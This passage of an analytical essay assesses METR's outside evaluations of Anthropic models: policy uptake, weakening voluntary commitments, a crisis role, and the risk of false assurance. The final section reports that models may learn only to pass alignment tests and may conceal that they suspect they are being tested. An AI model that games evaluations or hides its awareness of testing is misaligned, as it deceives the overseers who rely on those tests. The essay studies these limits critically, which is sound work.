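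METR probably affected when and how plainly Anthropic made its statement more than what Anthropic believed, though no public document shows this. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that would be true whether or not he had learned them from METR.

It is also unclear how much the statement will change what Anthropic does. According to Zinner, Anthropic's policy says that at this stage the company plans to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for threatening behaviour by employees or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research and test more systematically whether its models are aligned. In November, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic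 says it can't commit to following them alone. Anthropic has publicly reclassified its situation, but so far there is no public evidence that it has delayed a model or slowed its research because of METR's findings.

### Whether governments use the evidence

The Belfer study also looked for signs that policymakers had taken up the 211 adverse findings. It documented this for 40 (19%), and only one case involved binding action. Governments may use more evidence than they cite. METR advises the European AI Office, works with the UK AI Security Institute and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force, so some of its advice could reach officials without a public record. Laws also take years to pass, and a flaw in one model will often be gone before a legislature could vote on it.

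Even so, a single binding action in more than three years is very little. Evaluators have been much better at producing evidence than governments have been at using it to impose requirements. This is partly because the laws that would let officials act are new, but officials also often lack the details they need. The House of Commons committee that asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report did not get it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let Congress compel the company to provide evidence, a power METR lacks.

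Findings also lose detail when news reports summarise them. AP (2026) summarised METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily grade the result. A politician who read only the summary would know that something important had happened but might be too confident about the size of the speedup.

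### Practices that can weaken before others copy them

The theories about rivals and about law both depend on developers continuing good voluntary practices. Anthropic's risk reports are a promising example. In Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, a writer who had doubted the reports' value concedes he was wrong, because the August report disclosed alarming facts that Anthropic could have kept to itself. If other developers published similar reports, outsiders would learn much more about those developers.

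But rivals can also copy a developer that weakens its commitments. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revised policy as an excuse to do the same without adding anything in return. Rivals have to spend money to match a developer's improvement, but they can match a weaker promise for free. In a milder case, OpenAI followed Anthropic's example with embedded assessments but gave most of its evaluators less access.

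Lawmakers have already borrowed from voluntary practice, but the American state laws hold developers to frameworks that the developers write themselves. A developer can therefore weaken its own legal requirements without a vote by lawmakers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy since the previous report. Such a change may be an improvement, for instance if nobody could measure the old threshold. But lawmakers who want to preserve a good practice have to write its important parts into the law, as the EU code does with outside testing.

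### An expert body for a crisis

The idea of a trusted body ready for a crisis is the hardest to test, because such a body may seem to achieve little for years and then matter a great deal. The break-in at Hugging Face was a partial test. METR had staff ready to investigate it and help brief Congress. A new organisation could hardly have done this so quickly.

The case also shows how limited METR's role would be in a larger emergency. The investigators had limited access, and only because OpenAI agreed to it. A developer that feared prosecution might not agree.

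METR would also need the trust of whoever held power at the time. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time and has funded much AI safety work. An official who distrusts that movement may ignore METR's reports, however neutral they are. Barnes's insistence on explaining rather than persuading could help over time, especially if METR sometimes reaches conclusions that its supporters dislike. A government institute would depend less on this trust, though a new administration can change its leaders and priorities.

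### The worry about false assurance

Outside evaluation could also do harm by making people feel safer than they should. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026), a legal scholar questions whether Anthropic's arrangement with evaluators will create meaningful oversight. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's science and independence.

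The scientific doubts are well founded. Cotra points out that a developer's training may have taught its models only to do well on alignment tests. Models can also hide that they suspect they are being tested. Besides the results for Mythos Preview, Apollo cites work in which Anthropic translated a model's internal states into text and found signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it.

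A weak test can make things worse if people rely on it too much. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and careful monitoring after release prevents harm from half of those. With monitoring alone, 5 models cause harm. If an outside test catches 4 of the 10 dangerous models and the developer fixes them but stops monitoring the models that passed, the remaining 6 all cause harm. If the developer keeps monitoring the models that passed, only 3 cause harm.

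A test that misses most dangers can still be useful, as long as it doesn't replace a precaution that works better. There is no public evidence that a developer has dropped a precaution because an outside evaluation went well. But a good result could also make customers or lawmakers less demanding, and probably nobody would record the result as the reason.

Evaluators mainly reply that they tell readers about these limits. METR refused to call its 2023 pilots audits, and Jurkovic and colleagues described their October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report as relatively lightweight. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. An organisation that wanted to sell reassurance would not advertise the weakness of its own measurements. Without outside evaluators, people would also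 have to rely on what developers say about themselves, which could be more misleading.

This is a good defence of the evaluators, but their warnings appear mostly in their own reports. Many more people will see a launch page that names METR than will read METR's account of what it could not test. A developer could reduce the risk of false assurance by stating the evaluator's most important reservation wherever it mentions the evaluation. For Opus 5.5, that would mean telling customers that METR did not try to judge whether the model was aligned.
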